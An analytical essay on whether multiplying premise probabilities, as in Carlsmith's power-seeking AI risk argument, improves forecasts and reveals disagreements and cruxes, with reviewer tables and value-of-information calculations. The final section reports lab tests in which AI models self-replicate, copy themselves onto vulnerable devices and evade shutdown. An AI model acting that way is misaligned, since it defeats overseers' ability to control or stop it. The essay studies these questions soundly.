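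Suppose the election is an even race and the forecaster's two conditional probabilities are each typically off by ten points. Their average is typically off by only about seven points if the errors are independent, but by the full ten if they are identical. Ravinder and his colleagues showed that the benefit depends on how noisy the component judgments are and how strongly their errors are related. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) extends this work to how many cases to use.

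The weights in such an average add up to 100%, so adding another case does not in itself raise or lower the answer, whereas adding another premise to a chain can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. Evidence that averaging over cases reduces random error is therefore poor evidence for multiplying premises.

### From quantities to probabilities

One of the 1975 questions does look a lot like a chain. To estimate how many Americans had dropped out of high school in 1969, students gave the population, the percentage of people in school or college, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of high schoolers who dropped out. Each percentage after the first is conditional on the one before. Working in parts cut the typical error from a factor of more than 5 to a little over 2 in two groups, but made no difference in the third.

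However, nobody can drop out of high school without having been in high school, so this chain, unlike most chains about the future, leaves out no alternative paths. If each estimate in it is right, the product is also right.

The students had also been to high school and had probably known somebody who dropped out. Carlsmith's later premises, like the late steps in jefftk's cryonics model, describe situations nobody has experienced.

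Breaking an estimate into parts also has less room to correct overestimates of probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A guess at the number of car accidents can be a hundred times too high, but if the right probability is 5%, a direct estimate can be at most twenty times too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong thought that very small numbers might confuse people in the same way as very large ones. Their example was the chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. The idea is plausible, and it would be a good reason to multiply when estimating the risk of something like a reactor accident, but they did not test any probabilities that small. A conclusion that informed people put somewhere between 1% and 50% is not extreme in MacGregor and Armstrong's sense, and for quantities that were not extreme, multiplying usually made estimates less accurate.

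### What tournament forecasters write down

Some good forecasters recall multiplying premises all the time. If they do, forecasting tournaments should contain evidence of whether it works. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects much of what that project learned from hundreds of questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, advises forecasters to break intractable problems into tractable ones. A one-hour training course that the project gave to randomly chosen forecasters improved accuracy in all four years.

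The course taught many things at once, so its success cannot be credited to any one of them. The project also asked trained forecasters to label their explanations with the principles they had used. Only one principle, looking at how often similar events had happened before, was associated with significantly better forecasts. The list of principles did not include breaking questions up, so this result is not evidence against doing so. The closest item on the list was the use of mathematical and statistical models.

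Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed the question more directly in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They had a language model score 55,463 explanations from the same tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning. One pattern, which they call a Fermi breakdown, is splitting the problem into sub-problems, solving each and combining the answers. They predicted that it would be associated with greater accuracy.

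The researchers did not measure whether multiplying estimates helped or hurt accuracy, because fewer than 1% of the explanations showed the method and they had decided in advance to drop any pattern that rare. This rarity is some evidence against the recollection that top forecasters used the method constantly, but it doesn't refute it. Half the explanations were 35 words or shorter, so forecasters may have used the method without writing it down, and the sample included ordinary forecasters as well as the best ones.

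Karvetski and colleagues also analyzed the 5,190 explanations that other forecasters had rated for usefulness. Longer explanations got much better ratings (the correlation between the rating and the square root of the word count was 0.62), but length was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, although it was 0.19 in a later study with different questions and raters. A six-premise argument may look careful to readers partly because it is long.

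### Language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, once directly and once in parts, without it remembering the first answer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions about events later that year. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, one of which told the model to break the forecast into key events, estimate the probability of each and combine them, "considering how probabilities compound".

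They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Breaking the question into events worsened the score by 0.007. A more general prompt to estimate the main components and combine them worsened it by 0.008, and splitting the remaining time into shorter periods improved it by 0.008. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

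The event prompt did not lower the forecasts either. They averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the plain request. This is mild evidence that asking for parts doesn't always lower the answer. But the models were poor forecasters, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.23, and many of the questions had no natural series of steps. One was whether a French airport would be warmer on one day than it had been a week before.

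Two other prompts clearly worsened the score. One told the models to start from a general probability and revise it after each piece of information, which worsened the score by 0.030. The other, written by experienced human forecasters, asked for two or three related statements and the odds of the event if each were true. It worsened the score by 0.023 in a second experiment that also included two newer reasoning models. Both prompts ask for the kind of conditional judgments a chain needs, though neither asks for a chain.

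*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result with stronger models. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions relevant to the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

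They call the improvement significant. When they repeatedly resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the smaller questions helped in 94.4% of the samples, so the evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. The comparison was also uneven, because the forecasts that used smaller questions benefited from extra research, most of it done two days later. Gemini treated the smaller forecasts as further information and gave what was in effect a direct estimate, without multiplying anything.

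The gain seems to have come from better calibration. Bosse and colleagues split the score into calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the rate at which events happen, and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which got slightly worse. All the models they tested on the full question set had overestimated how often events would happen, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events occurred. The published figures do not show whether the smaller questions lowered those forecasts. If they did, that would fit the reason Gregory Lewis gave in the forum exchange, that considering the steps in between tempers the expectations of people who expect too much drama.

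Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, did combine the numbers mechanically. Their system, AuditForecast, starts from a base probability, which it calculates with a statistical model where it can. It then looks for relevant facts that the base probability leaves out and multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) by a number it assigns to each fact. A base probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. A fact with a multiplier of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and a second fact with a multiplier of 0.5 lowers them to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

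On 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an agent that searched the web and then stated a probability directly. Both used GPT-5.4. AuditForecast's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1225 against 0.1342 on questions from the betting site Polymarket, and 0.0870 against 0.1028 on questions from its rival Kalshi. It also beat the probabilities implied by market prices on both sites. Two other models also did better with AuditForecast.

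This shows that explicit arithmetic can be part of an accurate forecast, even though the revise-as-you-go prompt did so badly with older models. It does not show that multiplying premises works, because much of the benefit may come from the statistical model and the better-directed search. The system also differs from multiplying premises in that its multipliers can be above or below 1, so a longer list of facts does not inherently lower the answer. It also merges or discards facts that share a cause.

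### The missing test of long chains

None of these experiments compared a long chain of conditional probabilities with a direct estimate on questions whose answers later became known. The closest one used a prompt that asked models to break a forecast into events, but it let the models decide how many events to use and how to combine them. These results therefore don't show whether a product like Carlsmith's is more or less accurate than a direct estimate.

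Even a proper experiment could easily miss the error that critics worry about. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time and multiplied estimates put them at 5%. Those estimates are half what they should be, but compared with forecasting 10%, they worsen the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average (0.05 squared). That is less than half the standard error on the event prompt's result in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, so a bias of this size would not have shown up there.

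Distinguishing such a small difference from chance by the usual margin of two standard errors would take nearly 600 independent questions. Checking the forecasts against the number of events that happened takes fewer. With about 150 questions, a forecaster who said 5% each time would expect seven or eight events but see about 15.

The questions would need to involve several things that must go right in turn, such as whether a bill will clear a committee, pass both houses and be signed. The experimenters could randomly assign forecasters to give a direct estimate, a chain of three premises or a chain of six. If the six-premise chains gave lower probabilities than the three-premise chains on the same questions, the number of premises would be affecting the estimates, and the outcomes would show whether the longer chains were more accurate. Finding enough questions need not be hard, since Bosse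 and colleagues automatically generated 1,499 in under a week.

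## Do written premises show where people disagree?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while another, Roman Yampolskiy, puts it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey on the reasons for such disagreements. The numbers alone don't show those reasons, because someone who answers "zero" may doubt that anyone will ever build dangerous machines, or may expect them soon but feel sure that people will stay in control.

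If two people assign probabilities to the same premises, we can compare their answers and see where they disagree. Defenders of breaking arguments into premises can value this comparison even though nobody has shown that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives accurate results. Carlsmith also hoped his figures would allow such comparisons. Dozens of people have since given their own probabilities for his six premises, so we can check how well this works.

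### Who filled in the premises

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's draft to a range of reviewers with a questionnaire. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy admitted that the premises were imprecise but still asked for rough probabilities, arguing that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible". Twelve reviewers allowed Carlsmith to publish their answers, and he added replies to some of them. The reviewers weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from their answers what experts in general believe.

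Ten of the twelve gave definite figures for at least five premises. The table lists Carlsmith's premises in their original order under short names: timelines (the systems become feasible), incentives (to build them), alignment difficulty (safe ones are much harder to build), high-impact failures (some do enormous damage), disempowerment (humanity permanently loses power) and catastrophe (that loss is an existential catastrophe).

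| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Joe Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
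| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

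The reviewers gave the overall figures themselves, so these may not equal the products of their premise probabilities. The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist, who gave mostly upper and lower limits and put the overall risk below 0.001%, and Nate Soares, who used three premises instead of six and put it above 77%.

Superforecasters, people selected for their excellent record in forecasting tournaments, also assessed Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for this work. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, read the report and answered a similar questionnaire alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the company took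 the median of everyone's latest answer to each question.

### Splitting a gap between two people

Carlsmith's product is 5.1% and Garfinkel's is 0.4%, so they differ by a factor of about 12.7. To see where that comes from, divide each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by Garfinkel's. The six ratios multiply to 12.7. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the gap becomes a sum with one term for each premise. If C and G are the two products, and c₁ to c₆ and g₁ to g₆ are the probabilities, then

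log(C / G) = log(c₁ / g₁) + log(c₂ / g₂) + … + log(c₆ / g₆)

Each term divided by the total is that premise's share of the gap. The shares are the same for any base of logarithm.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 30% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 2.67 | 39% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 1.30 | 10% |
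| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 11% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 9% |

Almost 70% of the gap comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and timelines. Two people who wanted to understand why their estimates differed so much would do well to start there, and could skip the incentives for building such systems. (A large gap is not necessarily a crux, since the answer to the question might not change either person's view much.)

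Ratios measure a premise's share of the disagreement better than percentage points do, because they don't depend on whose figures we start from. If Carlsmith adopted Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty, his product would fall by 3.2 points, from 5.1% to 1.9%. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's 40%, his would rise by only 0.7 points, from 0.4% to 1.1%. Either way, the product changes by a factor of 2.67.

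Written premises can also show a disagreement that the overall figures hide. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%. But Wallace gives a 10% chance that the systems will be feasible by 2070, while the engineer gives 90%. If the first three premises are true, Wallace puts the chance of high-impact failures at 95%, while the engineer puts it at 10%, expecting early warnings and feedback to prevent them. Each difference is a factor of about nine, and the two almost cancel because they run in opposite directions.

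### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

The superforecasters' final figure for the overall risk was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Yet their medians were higher than his on both the question about AI progress and the question of whether such systems would be hard to make safe.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, Sept 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith ÷ May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
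| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.89 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.69 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |

The superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The disagreement is about the last three premises. If the first three hold, Carlsmith's remaining figures imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%. The estimates differ most by far on disempowerment, by a factor of eight.

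The logarithms still add up here, but the shares are awkward to read. The last three premises account for about 122% of the gap and the first three for minus 22%, because the differences on the first three are in the opposite direction. The ratios in the last column are easier to follow.

The superforecasters' medians were already above Carlsmith's on the first three premises and below on the last three in September 2022, before they had discussed anything. That makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of the final round. But it is a pattern in medians, and each median may come from a different person, so perhaps nobody held this set of six views. The medians also need not multiply to the overall median. (Here they give 0.2%, not 1%.)

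The superforecasters' individual answers from 2022 vary widely. For high-impact failures, they range from 0.001% to 100%. The superforecasters therefore disagree with one another at least as much as their median answers differ from Carlsmith's.

In a separate survey, experts and the whole group of respondents also differed most on disempowerment. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put Carlsmith's premises to 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves full or marginal experts, after dropping the 2070 deadline and adding a premise that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. The average estimates multiply to 29.6% for the experts and 18.7% for the whole group. The experts put disempowerment at 76%, and the whole group put it at 57%.

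Bates concludes that this premise drives almost all of the difference. Splitting the logarithm puts its share lower, at about 62%, and the next largest share, about 23%, comes from the added premise. The practical advice based on Bates's conclusion still seems sound. Anyone who wants to bring the others closer to the experts' view should explain why a misbehaving AI would be hard to contain, and need not spend much time on why alignment is hard, since the two averages on that question were close, at 76% and 73%.

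### When people read a premise differently

All these comparisons assume that two people who assign a probability to the same sentence are answering the same question. The reviews give several reasons to doubt this assumption.

Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost anything else written on the subject, but he was still unsure what would count as permanently disempowering humanity. Killing everyone or imprisoning everyone under a government of AIs clearly would. But he could see a case either way for the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the copies count as human and how far people intended the handover. He called it an edge case if humans gave up their power through voluntary trades that most of them would not have wanted on reflection.

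So Carlsmith's 40% and Garfinkel's 30% may be probabilities for somewhat different sets of outcomes, and some of that premise's 11% share of their disagreement may come from reading the words differently. Garfinkel said the vagueness was one reason he found it hard to assign a probability at all.

The problem is clearest in the superforecasters' answers on the last premise, that losing power would be a catastrophe. In 2022, nine of the 21 answered 95% or more, eight answered 20% or less, and nobody gave a figure between 20% and 50%. Some of this split may be a real disagreement about values, since a person might think that AIs would use the future better than we would. Carlsmith regards the question as largely philosophical and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

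But some of the low answers look like misreadings. One superforecaster gave 5% for disempowerment, 6% for the last premise and 5% for the overall risk. If the 6% assumed that humanity had already lost power, the overall risk should have been far below 5%, so the forecaster seems to have read the last premise as a question about the overall risk. Carlsmith suspected a similar misreading by the anonymous computer scientist, who put the same premise far below 0.1%. If enough people made this mistake, part of the factor of 2.4 between Carlsmith and the superforecasters doesn't reflect real disagreement.

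People can also seem to agree on a premise only because they read it differently. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the kind of system Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would exist by then. Both figures could be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether that difference justified such a large gap. If the forecasters had a weaker kind of system in mind for his first premise, they may expect less progress in AI than their 80% suggests. They would also have had good reason to think disempowerment unlikely, because weaker systems are easier to stop.

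One superforecaster answered every question twice because of worries about the definition of "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for understanding how gaining power would affect one's plans. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers for the public table. In Bates's survey, respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant.

Written premises don't cause these misunderstandings, though, and they make some of them easier to find. A person who says only "5%" may also have an unusual idea of what disempowerment is, and nobody would know to ask. It is risky to compare people's numbers without checking that they understand the argument in the same way. Garfinkel restated the whole argument in his own words, which let Carlsmith confirm that Garfinkel had basically understood it as he meant it.

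### When the list itself shapes the answer

The shares also depend on how the author divided the argument. Carlsmith's three-premise version combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise. Garfinkel's figures for the three multiply to 11% and Carlsmith's to 25%, so the combined premise supplies 31% of their gap, just ahead of timelines. In the six-premise version, none of the three supplies more than 11%, and timelines is a clear second. Alignment difficulty is the biggest single difference in both versions, but a reader who saw only the six-premise version could easily dismiss the later stages.

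In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. He gives 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% for catastrophe given both. Carlsmith's figures, regrouped to match, are 65%, roughly 32% and 25%. The match is imperfect because the 32% also requires strong incentives, but the difference on timelines clearly explains little of the gap between their overall estimates. This rough comparison can't show whether Soares mainly expects more high-impact failures or less success in recovering from them.

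Some of the disagreement can also fall outside the list of premises. The logarithms divide up the gap between the products, but a product leaves out alternative paths to catastrophe. Lifland put the risk from the six premises at 30%, but the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. For example, he thought people might deploy systems that were not even superficially attractive. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he also complains that dividing up the risk as Carlsmith does may bias everyone toward low estimates, in which case two readers could agree on every premise and still share the same mistake.

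Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Thorstad's product is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and nearly half of that gap, measured in logarithms, comes from his 0.1% for alignment difficulty. If he had written 1%, the gap would have been ten times smaller. But few people have a feel for differences between such small chances, as Hickman found when she forecast Xi Jinping's future. Thorstad clearly thinks this premise is very unlikely, but its exact share of the gap isn't reliable. The method fails completely for the superforecaster who gave disempowerment 0.0%, because it would require dividing by zero.

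Comparing estimates premise by premise can also break down a difference too small to mean anything. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers on the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he would now raise to about 4%. He thought his estimate was lower mainly because he was more hopeful about possible remedies, but called such differences tiny compared with the uncertainty. Carlsmith's own estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so a premise-by-premise breakdown of the difference between Shah's 4% and Carlsmith's 5% could mostly reflect their moods.

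Shah's precaution matters for the other reviewers too, because they read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own. Four of the ten in the table gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row. They may have considered the premises and agreed, but people without a strong view tend to keep the author's number, so a share of zero is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

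### One disagreement or several?

The objections so far concern individual lines of the list. A more serious objection is that several lines may reflect the same underlying disagreement. The five reviewers in the table who gave the highest figures for alignment difficulty put disempowerment at 76% on average, compared with 35% for the other five. These are conditional probabilities, so a reviewer could consistently think alignment very hard and disempowerment very unlikely, but most did not.

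A 2023 analysis on the forum LessWrong compared every pair of premises and found mostly positive correlations between the reviewers' answers. It suggests that broad beliefs about the world influence several answers at once. For instance, someone who thinks AI abilities will jump suddenly will expect alignment to be hard, because methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working. The same person will expect disempowerment, because people would have little time to respond. Similarly, a belief that society gives in to powerful incentives could raise the figures for both incentives and high-impact failures.

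The analyst says we should put almost no trust in the statistical result. The analysis used only about a dozen people, and their answers go into every correlation, so fifteen positive correlations would be nothing like fifteen separate pieces of evidence. It also left out one reviewer and had to spread Soares's figures over premises he had not answered separately.

Bates's larger survey supports the same conclusion. Someone discussing the results proposed comparing the product of each respondent's own answers with products that take each premise's answer from a random respondent. Suppose an optimist gives two premises 20% each and a pessimist gives them 80% each. Their own products are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. Mixing their answers at random gives 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%, which average 25%. In the survey, respondents' own products averaged about 17% and the mixed ones about 10%. Missing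 answers make the comparison inexact, but people who gave a high figure for one premise evidently tended to give high figures for others.

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for half of the gap between Carlsmith and Garfinkel. If a single belief about sudden progress were behind both differences, it would matter more than timelines or anything else on the list, but the list doesn't include it. Garfinkel also gives lower probabilities than Carlsmith on all five premises where they differ, as we would expect if he were simply more optimistic. This is weak evidence that he is, because five coin flips all land the same way one time in sixteen.

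A general tendency toward optimism explains the superforecasters' medians less well, because it would have lowered all six figures, and three of them were higher than Carlsmith's. Nor does it easily explain why Wallace and the engineer differ sharply on two premises, in opposite directions. When differences point both ways, the list of premises shows something that neither an overall figure nor a label like "optimist" could convey.

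The claim that written premises show where people disagree therefore holds up well for large differences, especially ones that remain when the premises are regrouped. It does not hold for each premise's exact share of the disagreement, and the premise with the largest share need not be the source. To find the source, readers also need people's reasons. Garfinkel's least favorite part of the argument was the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, and he thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't. Readers can see from his 15% for alignment difficulty that such doubts matter a great deal to his estimate, but they have to read his review to learn what the doubts are.

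## Do written premises reveal what would change minds?

Carlsmith and Garfinkel disagree most about alignment difficulty. So they know where to start talking, but not what either could learn that would change his mind, since nobody can look up how hard it will be to make future AI systems safe. A crux has to be a question that someone can answer in time to matter, and the answer has to be able to change the conclusion.

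Two people can disagree widely about a question whose answer wouldn't change either person's forecast. Suppose Maya is 90% sure that the campsite shop will be open next weekend and Tom is only 10% sure. This may be their biggest disagreement about the trip, but if both would go anyway, the answer won't change their forecasts of whether they'll go. A premise that the conclusion needs matters more, because the conclusion becomes much less likely if the premise is false. But learning that such a premise is true can still change the forecast very little. Carlsmith is 95% sure of his last premise, and becoming certain of it would raise the product of his probabilities only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

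### What an answer is worth

To measure a crux, a forecaster needs the probability that the answer is yes (q), the forecast she would make after a yes (p₁) and the one she would make after a no (p₀). Her present forecast, p, has to be the weighted average of the other two:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Maya forecasts a 36% chance that she will go camping. There is a 60% chance of a dry Saturday, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 40% chance of a wet one, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 36%. She knows that Saturday's weather will change her forecast, but she can't expect it to go up or down on balance, because if she could, she should change it now.

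She can expect to become less uncertain, though. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when she is sure of the outcome to 1 when she thinks it is fifty-fifty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value of information (VOI) of a question is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her entropy:

VOI = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Maya's 36% estimate has an entropy of 0.94 bits. If she learned that Saturday would be dry, 0.97 bits would remain, and if she learned that it would be wet, none would. On average she expects 0.58 bits to remain, so learning the weather would give her 0.36 bits, or 38% of what she would gain by learning whether she will go.

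Questions about AI risk are usually worth far less. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 15.7%. Even with changes that large, the question is worth only about 2% of what she would gain from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. Questions worth that much ranked among the better ones in their study.

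### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

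*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in that earlier tournament had barely moved either side. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not really engaged with each other's arguments. So this time the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants met in pairs on video calls, summarized each other's views and tried to think of cruxes.

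The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policymakers' response as the reason. The estimates aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, because the study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It would not count a future in which billions of people survive but have no power over what happens.

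The skeptics and the concerned participants could each describe the other group's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. Several skeptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time. One concerned participant replied, in effect, that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right. The skeptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting, so a longer or more careful chain of premises might not have changed their minds.

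Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and wrote four more careful ones that took about an hour. Participants estimated the probability of a yes and the risk after a yes, and the researchers calculated the estimate after a no. The table shows five of the questions, with the median answer in each group. The last column compares each question's value with the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

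| Question, by about 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk after yes / no | Skeptics' risk after yes / no | Share of maximum VOI (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
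| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0.00% |

(Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row need not average out as one person's would.)

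The two groups disagreed most about required testing, where they differed by 70 percentage points, but learning the answer would not have changed the median person's mind in either group. The largest disagreement was therefore not the question most likely to change minds.

In both groups, the most valuable question due by 2030 was whether people the participants trusted would change their minds. The five safety researchers in the third row include Soares and Nanda, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected any such change to come from surprising new evidence. If so, the question is a proxy for evidence that participants couldn't yet describe, and no list of premises would have included that evidence.

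There was also a trade-off between a quick answer and an informative one. The concerned group's most valuable question was whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. It was worth 8.9% of the maximum, nearly four times as much as their best question for 2030, but they might have to wait more than forty years for the answer.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

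Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question should narrow the disagreement between each skeptic and each concerned participant, because a question can be valuable to two people without bringing their views closer together. The best question on this measure, in the second row of the table, was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar project, would conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild".

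The pair with the median score on this question illustrates the result. A skeptic called Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15%. A yes would raise his estimate to 0.22%, and a no would lower it to 0.196%. Yael puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%. A yes would raise her estimate to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. A yes would widen the gap between their estimates to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to about 19.

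Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities of a yes into one figure, 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. (The published figure is 21.48, or 5.35% less, apparently because the percentage comes from a logarithmic score.)

By her own figures, Yael shouldn't expect the gap to narrow. Her two possible estimates average to the 22.9% she already holds, and Blake's estimate hardly changes. The pair expect to converge only because their combined 22% chance of a yes gives weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely. That 22% is about 9 percentage points below Yael's own figure, and her estimate after a yes is about 11 points higher than after a no. Multiplying 9% by 11 points gives the one point of expected narrowing.

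An answer can bring two people together in this way only if they disagree about what it will be and it would change at least one person's estimate. The question about required testing fails because the answer wouldn't change anyone's estimate. A question whose answer would change Yael's estimate a lot would also fail if Blake agreed with her about how likely a yes was and his own estimate would hardly move.

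The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far the answer to any question can be expected to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, since a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1%. A yes answer would multiply the median skeptic's estimate of the risk by ten, but that is still an increase of less than one percentage point.

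Perhaps several questions together would do better, but the researchers didn't ask for estimates that assumed several answers at once. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a median chance of 40% that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms, and the skeptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when such harms would happen, which a question that closes in 2030 can only partly settle.

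### Has the crux been answered?

The question stays open until the end of 2030, and METR doesn't appear to have published a conclusion that would settle it early. Laboratory tests provide some evidence for a yes on parts of it. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news story, reports a test by Palisade Research in which Claude Opus 4.6 copied itself 81% of the time, compared with 6% for the older Claude Opus 4. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that in research Anthropic published in October 2026, stronger models completed every step from finding a vulnerable device to copying themselves onto it, though only in simplified tests.

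Those tests don't establish that a model could keep itself running on the open internet while people tried to shut it down. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that, outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. But that doesn't settle what agents are capable of, which is the crux.

Without an answer, nobody can check whether the participants will change their estimates as they predicted. A "yes" might also settle less than the participants hoped. One skeptic pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that people would probably strengthen their safeguards after the discovery. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time.

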